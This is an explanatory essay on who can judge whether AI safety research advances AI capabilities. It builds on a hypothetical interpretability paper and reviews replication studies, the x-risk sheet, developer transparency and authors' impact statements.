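# Who Can Judge Whether an AI Safety Paper Advances AI Capabilities

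## What a judge of capability side effects has to know

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Some of it also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks or cheaper to build. A capability side effect is a general increase in what AI systems can do that results from safety work. More capable systems can bring more risk, so it matters which safety papers have this effect. Four groups are in a position to judge: a paper's authors, its peer reviewers, its funders, and the reviewers inside AI companies who decide whether staff may publish a result.

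In a hypothetical example, a university group works on interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect and control dangerous behaviour by examining a model's inner workings as well as its output. The group changes how a small language model learns so that each of its internal units responds to one recognisable concept. The units become easier to read. The group also notices that the altered model reaches the usual accuracy with 5% less computing, so it costs 5% less to train. The group reports both results in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Does the paper advance AI capabilities, and who could judge that?

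Some real work comes close to this. A Stanford researcher's blog post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the study of attention (the mechanism by which most language models relate words to one another) with numerous fundamental improvements. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer. It traces which training examples give rise to induction heads, components that spot a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Highly repetitive material, mostly from LaTeX and XML files, made these heads form sooner. Artificial data of the same kind, generated with the smallest model in the study, then made them form sooner in models of various sizes. Stronger induction heads coincided with better in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Speeding up one mechanism doesn't amount to a cheaper training run, but a tool built to explain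 models did change how fast they learn something useful.

### A definition and a two-step test

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, compare three models. A researcher starts from model A and wants a higher score on some safety metric. Models B and C both have the higher score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's added capability a "capabilities externality", their name for a capability side effect. They prefer B because a smarter model avoids more failures but can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously or loses control of it. They do not hold that capabilities are bad in themselves. C may still be safer than A on the whole, but its safety score alone cannot establish that.

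In the paper, general capabilities are things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions. The 5% saving on the training bill is a less obvious example, but it qualifies because the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for authors in the paper's appendix, counts efficiency and scalability among general goals.

In their test, the researcher first measures how much the method changes the safety metric, such as a model's success at flagging anomalous inputs. The researcher then measures whether the method also changes correlates of general capabilities, such as the reward a model earns in Atari games or its accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks.) From these two measurements, the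 researcher can tell whether the balance between safety and capability improved. A more cautious researcher aims for a capability change near zero.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as an example. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate also tend to detect anomalies better, so building a better classifier could raise the safety score. They also show that other methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy. They are more doubtful about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers people prefer. They argue that users prefer smarter models, so training on preferences over ordinary tasks can amount to making the model more intelligent.

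Later work by an overlapping group shows why a judge needs the capability measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted a common capabilities component from models' scores on many benchmarks and measured how safety benchmarks correlate with it. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capabilities, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post on the same paper. That half included benchmarks of truthfulness and of alignment with human preferences. Bias benchmarks correlated only weakly, and benchmarks of sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user) correlated negatively. A better truthfulness score is therefore weak evidence of better safety until someone has checked whether the model simply became more capable.

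A judge who applied the test carelessly would wrongly clear the invented paper, because the altered model is more readable and equally accurate, like model B. Accuracy stayed the same only because the group held it fixed and let the computing vary. With the original computing budget, the altered model could get 1/0.95 times as much training, or about 5.3% more, and should come out slightly more accurate, which makes it a milder case of model C.

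### Four answers behind one verdict

Even a careful run of the test describes only the small model on which the group ran it. Whether the paper advances AI capabilities depends on four answers:

- Does the method raise capability in the paper's own setting?
- Does the gain survive at frontier scale, on the largest models that anyone trains?
- Do the developers of those models already have the method, or something that does the same job?
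- Would anyone adopt it?

The two-step test addresses the paper's own setting and nothing else.

Even that one answer takes care to get right. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point will end at slightly different accuracies, so confirming a 5% saving takes repeated runs and a comparison model that the group tuned as carefully as its own. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that their company, Guide Labs, trained with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. When the team compared architectures with and without the layer, across three orders of magnitude of computing, the layer imposed a small, fixed penalty. The model also came within about 10% of the average benchmark score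 of open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times more computing, which looks like a striking gain in efficiency. Only the first comparison isolates the interpretability method, and it shows no gain in capability.

The same work illustrates the difficulty with scale. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and its models are far larger than anything most academic groups can train. Madsen and colleagues extrapolate that their concept layer, which holds 4% of the parameters in their 8-billion-parameter model, would hold less than 1% at frontier scale. A scale test tries the method on a larger model or a longer training run to see whether the effect is still there. Researchers can also forecast from small runs, but a 5% saving is hard to detect that way. Madsen and colleagues predicted the prediction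 error of their 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats, the usual unit for this error. If, for illustration, the error is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05, then 5% more computing lowers an error of 2.5 nats by about 0.006 nats. Comparing forecasts with and without the method would cancel some of the shared inaccuracy, but the difference would still be hard to detect.

A forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, describes a case in which a small-scale gain may well have failed to carry over to frontier models. H3, an architecture from December 2022, replaces attention with a component whose computing cost grows more slowly as texts get longer. Its designers credited an Anthropic paper on induction heads with inspiring part of their analysis. The post's author took this as evidence that understanding models can feed capabilities, but doubted that this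 type of architecture would end up as the state of the art. One commenter went further, saying that other papers had credited interpretability in the same way but that none, as far as the commenter knew, had produced a real advance that persisted with scale. The commenter may not have known of every such advance, since outsiders see only what frontier developers choose to publish.

Judging whether developers already have a method requires private knowledge, meaning what only developers know, such as which methods they use, which they tried and dropped, and how they train their models. If a frontier developer found the same 5% two years ago by another route, the university group's paper gives that developer nothing, however sound the experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar idea, marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models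 and technologies already pose. A paper's marginal effect likewise depends on what its readers could do before they read it. That effect can differ between readers, because a method the leading company already has may be new to a competitor who reads the same paper.

Whether a developer adopts the method depends on how much money it saves and how much trouble it causes. A saving of five per cent on a $1,000 experiment is $50, too little to justify rewriting software, but on a $100 million training run it is $5 million, which is worth some engineering. The developer must weigh that saving against the work of adapting its code, the risk that the change destabilises a long run, and the chance that it spoils some other improvement already in place. A developer that wants readable models might adopt the method for its safety benefit and get the saving as a bonus.

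The answers multiply, and a calculation with invented numbers shows where a judge's ignorance hurts most. Let the judge put a probability of 0.9 on the saving being real in the small model, 0.3 on its surviving at frontier scale if it is real, 0.5 on developers not having it already, and 0.4 on someone adopting it if all of that holds. The probability that the paper makes frontier training cheaper is

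0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.054.

A flawless replication on the small model raises this probability only to 0.06. A successful scale test raises it to 0.2, and learning from a reliable source that every frontier developer already uses the method lowers it to zero. So even the most careful reader of the paper may be badly placed to judge it. A low probability doesn't settle the question either, because, as the commenter on H3 also pointed out, when so few advances last, we learn little from each failure, and a single success could have a very large effect.

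The calculation covers only the direct route, in which somebody uses the method as published. H3 came about indirectly, when other people designed the architecture after being inspired by the induction-heads paper. That paper was meant to explain how existing models work, so it had no new method to test with a before-and-after measurement. For side effects of this kind, a judge has to guess what readers will develop from an idea, and the paper's experiments provide no evidence about that.

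### Information, expertise, incentives and timing

Judges differ in the information they have, in the expertise to interpret it, and in their incentives.

Information here means the paper itself and the code, abandoned runs and private knowledge behind it. The university group can check how the 5% varied between runs, while a peer reviewer may see only the average. Neither knows what frontier developers already use.

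Expertise is the ability to turn information into a forecast. Someone who has trained very large models may recognise the new training method as a type whose effect tends to shrink as models get larger, while someone who has only trained small models could miss this even with the same logs.

A judge's incentives are what the judge stands to gain or lose from the verdict. They create a conflict of interest when they could lead the judge away from the accurate answer. It is not always obvious which way a conflict will bias the verdict. The university group may want to play down the 5% to an audience worried about safety and emphasize it to one that rewards efficient training. An engineer at a frontier developer might recognize within minutes that the method isn't new, but have an employer who would rather not disclose that.

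The judges also act at different times, and an unfavourable verdict is more useful while it can still change something. Funders decide before the work begins, when they can easily redirect a whole project, but they also have the least information. Nobody had noticed the 5% when the group wrote its grant proposal. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes paying only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold, but nobody can measure that correlation for a method that does not yet exist.

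Authors can judge side effects throughout the project. They can run the capability measurement as soon as the saving appears, then redesign the method, leave out a detail or delay the preprint. Internal review, a company's process for deciding whether its staff may publish, happens after results exist but before they are released, so it can still keep a finding private. It does not cover the invented paper, whose authors work at a university. Peer reviewers often receive a paper after the preprint is public. If they reject the invented paper because of its side effect, the conference will not publish it, but any developer who wants the 5% saving can still download the preprint.

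## What a paper cannot show about frontier systems

Even an expert can tell little from the invented interpretability paper about whether its 5% saving would hold at frontier scale, or whether frontier developers already have an equivalent. Nobody has run the experiment needed to find out whether it would hold, and only the developers know what they already have.

### How published gains fare on retesting

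Nearly all large language models are Transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Researchers have since proposed many changes to it, usually with experiments that showed an improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase and compared each with the same baseline, a model with 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, held either the parameter count or the amount of computing roughly constant. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation, and found that most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

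Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. To check for mistakes in their rebuilt versions, Narang and colleagues wrote to the creators of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the rebuilt version was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, and none reached the baseline. They concluded that many gains probably depend on implementation details that differ between codebases. This dependence would be hard to notice from the original papers alone.

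A few of the changes later spread widely. SwiGLU (a different formula inside each layer) and RMS normalisation (a simpler way of rescaling a model's internal signals) both helped in 2021 and are now standard in open language models. A judge who dismissed every small-scale gain would have been wrong about these two, though right most of the time.

In May 2026 a team at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained 20 versions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, an unmodified baseline and 19 modified versions. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens (fragments of words) under the same settings, then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. To measure how much this average varies by chance, they trained the baseline three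 times from different random starting points. The three averages ranged from 48.15% to 48.53%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

Six of the 19 modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six fell short by more than two, and seven were within two. But even if no modification had any effect, 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%, chance of producing at least one false positive. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Two of the six improvements remained significant: Softpick, which sets weak attention links to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where in each layer the model rescales its signals.

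Even those two results are less reliable than they look, because the correction relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs directly, which gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 gives about 0.10, which misses the threshold.

They then trained 13 of the 20 versions at 3 billion parameters, again without adjusting the settings. Three of them diverged, which means training became unstable and broke down. HybridNorm diverged from all three starting points they tried. The other two, SSMax and HyperConnections, had already done badly at 1.2 billion. Softpick was therefore the only modification that passed the correction and also trained successfully at 3 billion. The table gives the average scores of the eight modifications that beat the baseline at 1.2 billion, even slightly, and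 were also trained at 3 billion.

| Modification | What it changes | Score at 1.2 billion (%) | Score at 3 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets weak attention links to zero | 49.22 | 50.84 |
| HybridNorm | Moves the rescaling of signals | 48.96 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the inputs to attention | 48.82 | 51.29 |
| Sandwich Norm | Rescales signals before and after each step | 48.80 | 50.88 |
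| ReLU² | Uses a different formula inside each layer | 48.78 | 50.83 |
| Selective Attention | Learns to ignore distracting tokens | 48.74 | 50.97 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another formula | 48.63 | 51.58 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines two of the changes above | 48.52 | 51.08 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 48.29 | 49.89 |

The methods' ranking at 1.2 billion parameters was no guide to their ranking at 3 billion. Softpick dropped from first to sixth among the seven that finished, while QK-Norm with GeGLU, which had been indistinguishable from the baseline, came first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, but the scores in the table give −0.43. With seven methods and one run of each at the larger size, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

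The paper's title slightly obscures that most modifications had already failed at 1.2 billion parameters, when someone else rebuilt them under a common set of settings. Of the eight in the table, seven stayed ahead of the baseline at 3 billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. If luck matters about as much at 3 billion as at 1.2 billion, a single unlucky baseline run is unlikely to explain all seven. So these results give a judge more reason to doubt that a published gain will appear in another codebase than to doubt that a replicated gain will survive a small increase in size. But the largest model in the study was still far smaller than Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 and which has about a trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many.

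### Savings that depend on the settings

The invented paper claims cheaper training rather than higher scores, so work on optimizers is a closer match. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and a better one reaches the same accuracy with less computing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual choice, with ten alternatives, all carefully tuned. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

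Wen and colleagues also found that many of the twofold speed-ups in earlier papers came from comparing against a weak baseline. Several research groups had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Anyone who trains large models professionally would routinely tune the learning rate.

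Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported better results for some of the same optimizers in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the settings were adjusted for model size using rules the team had worked out. The advantage quickly vanished under the wrong rules. The team suspects that poorly chosen settings are the main reason earlier studies disagreed, though they say the experiments differ too much to reconcile fully. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, so at least one developer thought the method worth using at a scale hundreds of times beyond either study.

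Here, a lack of frontier experience hurts an otherwise expert reader. An academic who knows the literature thoroughly has learned from published recipes, some of them years out of date, and from models small enough for a university to train. Such a reader can still make some good guesses. HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters fits an instability in deep models that other researchers had described in 2020, so a specialist might have predicted it. But Zhao and colleagues offered that explanation after the runs had failed. How well experts predict results in advance is a separate question, covered in the discussion of peer reviewers.

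### From capability papers to safety papers

All of these retests concern methods whose developers were trying to improve capabilities and claimed to have done so. The invented group wanted readable units and found the saving by accident, which could make its result more or less trustworthy. People looking for a gain tend to try many variants and publish the best, so luck inflates their numbers. An accidental finding suffers less from this. But a group that doesn't care about speed has little reason to tune its baseline for speed, and an untuned baseline can easily produce an apparent saving of 5%.

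These studies therefore don't give a survival rate that we can apply to safety papers. The 0.3 used in the earlier calculation for whether the saving survives at frontier scale is still a guess. But the same caution applies to safety papers, because a small-scale gain from one codebase is weak evidence about a frontier training run, whatever the researchers' reason for studying the method.

The retests mostly give reason to guard against false alarms, in which a judge flags a paper that has no notable side effect. A judge can also miss a side effect and clear a paper that has one. A miss is likely when the paper reports no capability gain but contributes an idea that someone else later turns into one, as may have happened with H3. Testing the paper's own method at scale can't reveal that later gain.

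Muon has a similar history, although it belongs to capability research. As Qiu and colleagues recount, two researchers who were studying Shampoo noticed that its update becomes very simple without a certain running average. Take the gradient G, a matrix that tells the optimizer how to change a layer's parameters, and factor it as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. The simplified update is

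ΔW = −ηUVᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. It keeps the directions and treats them all as equally strong. The designers of Muon built an optimizer around a quick approximation of UVᵀ. A scale test of Shampoo would have told a judge how good Shampoo was, and nothing about Muon.

Safety research could produce the same sequence. If *Mechanistic Data Attribution* had only traced induction heads to training examples, there would have been no speed-up to measure, but any reader could have used the tracing to make the heads form sooner. Or suppose the invented paper's 5% saving disappears at scale, but one of its charts shows that concepts of grammar settle early in training and concepts of arithmetic settle late. An engineer who sees the chart might reorder the training data to match and save more than 5%.

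The chance that someone will find a valuable use for a paper's idea is hard to estimate because it depends on everyone who reads the paper. If 200 teams read it, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of finding such a use, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A judge who can't think of a use has therefore done very little to rule out that another reader will.

### What only developers know

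Even a perfect scale test would not show whether frontier developers need the method. Information about their current methods, failed trials, training recipes or internal benchmarks could change the verdict on the invented paper, in most cases in either direction.

If no frontier developer uses anything like the new method, the probability that the paper makes frontier training cheaper doubles from 0.054 to 0.108, because the 0.5 for "developers do not have it already" becomes 1. Partial overlap may well be more common than either all developers or none having the method. For example, a developer might have another technique that eliminates most of the same waste, so the new method would cut its training costs by 1% instead of 5%.

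Failed trials are harder to interpret. If a developer tried the same method on a large model and the training run diverged, it has good reason to think the saving is useless to it. But if it gave up on a similar idea because readable units reduced accuracy too much, and the university group has found a way around that problem, the paper would supply what the developer lacked. The result would look minor to an outsider, and only people who remembered the abandoned project would see its value.

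A training recipe covers the data, the optimizer, the schedule and the rules for changing settings as a model grows. The optimizer studies suggest how much the recipe could matter here. If the 5% saving comes from a poorly tuned baseline, a developer with a well-tuned recipe gains nothing. The saving could also vanish when another university tests it on a larger model, only because the university used the wrong scaling rules, and a developer with better rules might still get the full 5%.

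Internal benchmarks matter because the group compared its two models only on accuracy, and a developer may care more about something else, such as long programming tasks. Summary measures can hide large differences. In the Tencent experiments, a modification called Sigmoid Attention had a prediction error only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. A developer whose own tests found a weakness like that in the readable model would not adopt the method, however cheap the training.

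Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave some testimony about private improvements in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", innovations that deliver the same performance for less computing. He said these are often small (about 1.2 times), sometimes medium (about 2 times) and occasionally very large (about 10 times). A saving of 5% is a multiplier of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so it would take three or four such savings to match one of his small multipliers. If he is right, the invented paper offers a frontier developer less than a typical minor discovery of its own. However, Amodei gave no list that a reader could check, and he was arguing that a Chinese competitor's cheap models were less of a threat than people thought.

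### How little developers disclose

The best measure of what outsiders can learn is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their flagship models. The average score was about 41. The items most relevant to judging side effects are the 34 that cover what goes into building a model, including data, computing, training methods and code. Companies disclosed 9.2 of these on average, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each disclosed at most three.

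About half of the companies describe the stages of training and what each is for, and five describe the model's architecture in detail. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclose how much computing they used, including for experiments. Only IBM releases the code to train its model. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not disclose basic properties such as the model's size, so an outsider can't say exactly how much smaller a 3-billion-parameter test model is than their systems.

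These scores probably overstate how much the companies disclose that would help in judging side effects, since no item covers failed trials or internal benchmarks. IBM's cost breakdown gives a rough idea of how much experimentation outsiders don't see. For one 8-billion-parameter model, IBM estimates that it spent $2 million searching for good settings and another $2 million on the final run of pretraining, the main stage of training. Publishing the finished model and its recipe would still leave out most of what the company learned from the search.

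The index describes models from May 2025 and is weak evidence of a trend. Its average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable because 55 of the 100 items are new. Some individual companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Although AI21 Labs isn't a frontier developer, its 2024 figure is more than a thousand times the computing in each of the 3-billion-parameter runs at Tencent, as estimated by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token).

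Some private knowledge leaks. *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that this can happen when researchers gossip, move between companies, or try to reconstruct a method from public hints. A well-connected academic may therefore know more than the index suggests. But gossip is patchy, and a judge who relies on it usually can't show others why they should trust the verdict.

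### "We already had this"

A developer's statement that it already had the method in a new paper is the most relevant one anyone outside the author group can make. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because the evidence is in private code and logs. "Had" may mean that the developer uses the method in every training run, that someone once tried it on a small model, or that an engineer mentioned it in a meeting.

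DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 led to a dispute of this kind. DeepSeek had taught one model, R1-Zero, to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples from people. In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader asked whether the method had already been obvious to the big companies or Amodei was deliberately playing it down. No public information could settle that question.

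A statement that nobody can check still carries some information, but much less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that developers already have the method. Suppose also that they would say so 80% of the time if they did, and 30% of the time if they did not, whether because they had confused it with something similar or because they wanted to belittle the paper. After hearing the claim, the judge should put the probability that they have it at

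(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

The probability that the paper makes frontier training cheaper then falls from 0.054 to about 0.03, but it would have fallen to zero if the claim had been proven.

Developers could publish proof that they already use the method, but evidence that it was part of a successful frontier run would show every competitor that it works at scale, which the university group could not show. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough encourages others to try to reproduce it because they now know it can be done. A developer that doesn't want to speed up its competitors therefore has a reason to stay silent about a method it already uses, even when disclosure would show that the paper hadn't helped it.

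## Authors judging their own papers

University authors can't see what frontier developers already use, but they know things about their own work that nobody else does, including the runs they abandoned and the ideas they left out. It is hard to get them to report this accurately when the answer could embarrass them. The most direct attempt to do so is the x-risk sheet from Hendrycks and Mazeika.

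### The questions on the x-risk sheet

The sheet has 15 questions. The first eight are about how the work might reduce existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The next six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for clarifications. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing and tick a box for yes on questions 11 to 14. The table lists these six, with answers the invented university group could honestly give about its interpretability paper.

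| Question | What authors must state | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | The model is easier to inspect and no more accurate |
| 10. Red teaming | One way the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risk | Training costs 5% less |
| 11. General tasks | Whether it advances tasks that capability researchers usually study | Arguably yes, since the group trained a language model |
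| 12. General goals | Whether it helps with any of 19 listed goals, such as reasoning, planning and efficiency, or anything similar | Yes, efficiency |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Whether cognitive ability or education predicts how well people do at the skill in question | Not applicable |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Whether safety advances along with, or because of, other capabilities | Yes, the two came together |

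For question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the simplest case is that the work improves safety and has no appreciable side effect, and they invite authors to add what would change their minds. They use question 10 to make authors argue against themselves. They count ticks on 11 and 12 as evidence of a side effect, but not as decisive. They base question 13 on the fact that people are the one existing example of general intelligence. If a skill goes with general ability in people, they reason, improving it in a model may well improve the model's general capabilities. Question 14 reflects their view that researchers needn't advance capabilities to advance safety, because they already have plenty of other work to do.

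None of the six requires a measurement, even though the same paper recommends the two-step test. Authors also don't have to consider whether a side effect would survive at scale or whether developers already have the method. Question 5, in the first part of the sheet, comes closest. Authors tick it if they haven't demonstrated their findings on leading-edge tasks or models, or if the findings are highly sensitive to the training settings. Hendrycks and Mazeika included it because fragile results are less likely to make future systems safer, but a tick also means a side effect is less likely to reach frontier models.

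Authors tick question 8 if their approach strongly trades off against capabilities or economic value. Such a tradeoff would suggest that companies won't adopt the approach unless regulators require it, so authors have a legitimate reason to advertise a capability benefit. The hypothetical group could present its 5% saving as a selling point under question 8, then treat the same saving as minor under question 12.

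### Three examples with an empty box

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five example sheets for existing papers. In three of them, they wrote down a possible route to greater capabilities and then left the box for question 12 empty.

One of the three is for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a 2021 paper that both men co-authored. It introduced 25 text-based adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, produced text more efficiently. Under question 10, they acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research. They say they left question 12 unticked because the modification was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

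They are probably right that the effect was small. But question 12 covers anything that improves efficiency, and the modification improved it. They answered a narrower question about marginal effect, and relied on their own knowledge of the alternatives without naming any. The invented group could dismiss its 5% saving in the same way.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's second example is their own work on anomaly detection. They note that it could feed into active learning, in which a model selects the most useful examples to learn from, but they leave the box empty because there had been little crossover so far. The third example covers other researchers' paper on adversarial training, which makes models robust by training them on inputs designed to fool them. This method lowers accuracy and makes training more expensive, but later researchers used it to improve language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika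 left the box empty because they considered this a one-off gain with limited potential, and because it wasn't part of the original paper. The second reason would rule out every indirect side effect, including any contribution that research on induction heads made to H3.

A reader who counted only the ticks on question 12 would therefore miss all three. The written answers are more useful because they let a reader disagree with the authors about what is too small or too remote to count.

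### Four published sheets

Other researchers have since attached completed sheets to their papers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) concede the most, in *The Expertise Problem*. They studied RLHF with several teachers, each of whom rates some parts of a task reliably and others unreliably. They write that reward modelling, the part of RLHF that learns what people prefer, has already improved language models, and that further progress may hasten existential risk. They add that it could also let people with less expertise train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. They expect the work to do good on balance, but they call this uncertain and refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument.

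Most of that concession is about reward modelling in general, and it relies on other people's published results. Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe their own contribution as characterising a problem, without a general technique for solving it. Yet their paper contains something close to a capability measurement, since reward on standard tasks is the kind of measure the two-step test requires. In a simulated walking task, the average reward rose from 259 to 890 when the algorithm consulted the most expert teacher on each question instead of a random one. The gain overstates what anyone could achieve in practice, because the researchers gave the algorithm each simulated teacher's level of expertise, which nobody can observe directly in real people. An explanation of this result and its limits would have told readers more about this particular paper than the general concession did.

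In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe methods that find patterns in a model's internal activity corresponding to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They argue that this does not broadly improve the model's general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed and its behaviour is merely "nudged". Under red teaming, they say that people might become less worried about AI systems that only pretend to be well behaved, and that developers or countries might then race harder.

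Their own results weaken the denial. Increasing honesty raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. Hendrycks and Mazeika, both co-authors, had warned a year earlier that work on truthfulness can advance capabilities, because being truthful partly means being accurate. An appendix also reports results on ARC, a set of science exam questions. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat scored 43.1% when the team prompted it to rate the answers and 56.4% when they read its judgement from its internal activity. For the largest version, the scores were 71.8% and 77.2%.

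Zou and colleagues have a reasonable argument, because the model already contained the knowledge and a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. But a method that gets more correct answers from a fixed model is useful to anyone who wants correct answers. Their sheet would have been more convincing if they had discussed these results in it.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test models whose individual answers people can't grade by looking for contradictions between those answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must, to be consistent, give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Their whole answer to question 9 is "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." They accept that later efforts to make models pass such checks could improve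 capabilities, but say that this applies to all evaluation research and that their paper isn't particularly likely to have that effect.

Readers can't verify the sentence about removed ideas. Those ideas could have been valuable, trivial or easy to reconstruct from what remains, and the published paper would look the same. Readers can examine what the authors kept, including an appendix that tests prompts that make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consider the opposite of a question, or a simpler version of it, before making a forecast. A strict reader might call that a capabilities idea, although Fluri and colleagues doubt that adding complexity is the right way to deal with such flaws. Still, if their sentence is accurate, they kept the removed ideas from spreading before anyone outside the team had read them, which no later judge could have done.

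The last sheet is from a conceptual paper, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023), which argues that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world together. Hou and Green write that their framework hastens AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might, and they spend much of their answer on bad actors who could misuse it. They offer only general argument, but the paper has no method whose effects they could measure. Their denial is believable mainly because the paper contains nothing that a developer could use in a training run.

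None of the four sheets includes a measurement of how the authors' own work affects general capabilities. The one clear concession was fairly easy to make, because RLHF's contribution to better language models was already public.

### Broader impact statements at NeurIPS

Four sheets are too few to show how authors behave in general. There is much more evidence from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement of its positive and negative consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read a random sample of 300.

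The average statement was 169 words long. In roughly 10% of the papers, the authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The conference allowed this for work with no foreseeable application, and it was most common in theory (25%) and optimization (24%), compared with 1% in papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Optimization includes research on optimizers, which could well make training cheaper, yet authors in that field were among the least likely to discuss consequences.

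Only a rough figure exists for how often authors named negative consequences. Ashurst and colleagues found synonyms of "negative" in 80% of the statements and synonyms of "positive" in 90%. Synonyms of "limitation" appeared in 37%, and synonyms of "strength" in 60%. They call this a crude proxy. A word count can't distinguish a carefully described harm from a passing caveat, and it misses harms described in other terms.

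In the sample of 300, a few authors gave detailed cases, such as the use of their method in parole decisions. Some flatly stated that their work had no negative impacts. Others wrote mainly about benefits and added a brief caveat near the end, such as that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses. One group argued that its method improved on existing capabilities without introducing a radically new one, and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. The Jiminy Cricket sheet contains a similar argument about GPT-2.

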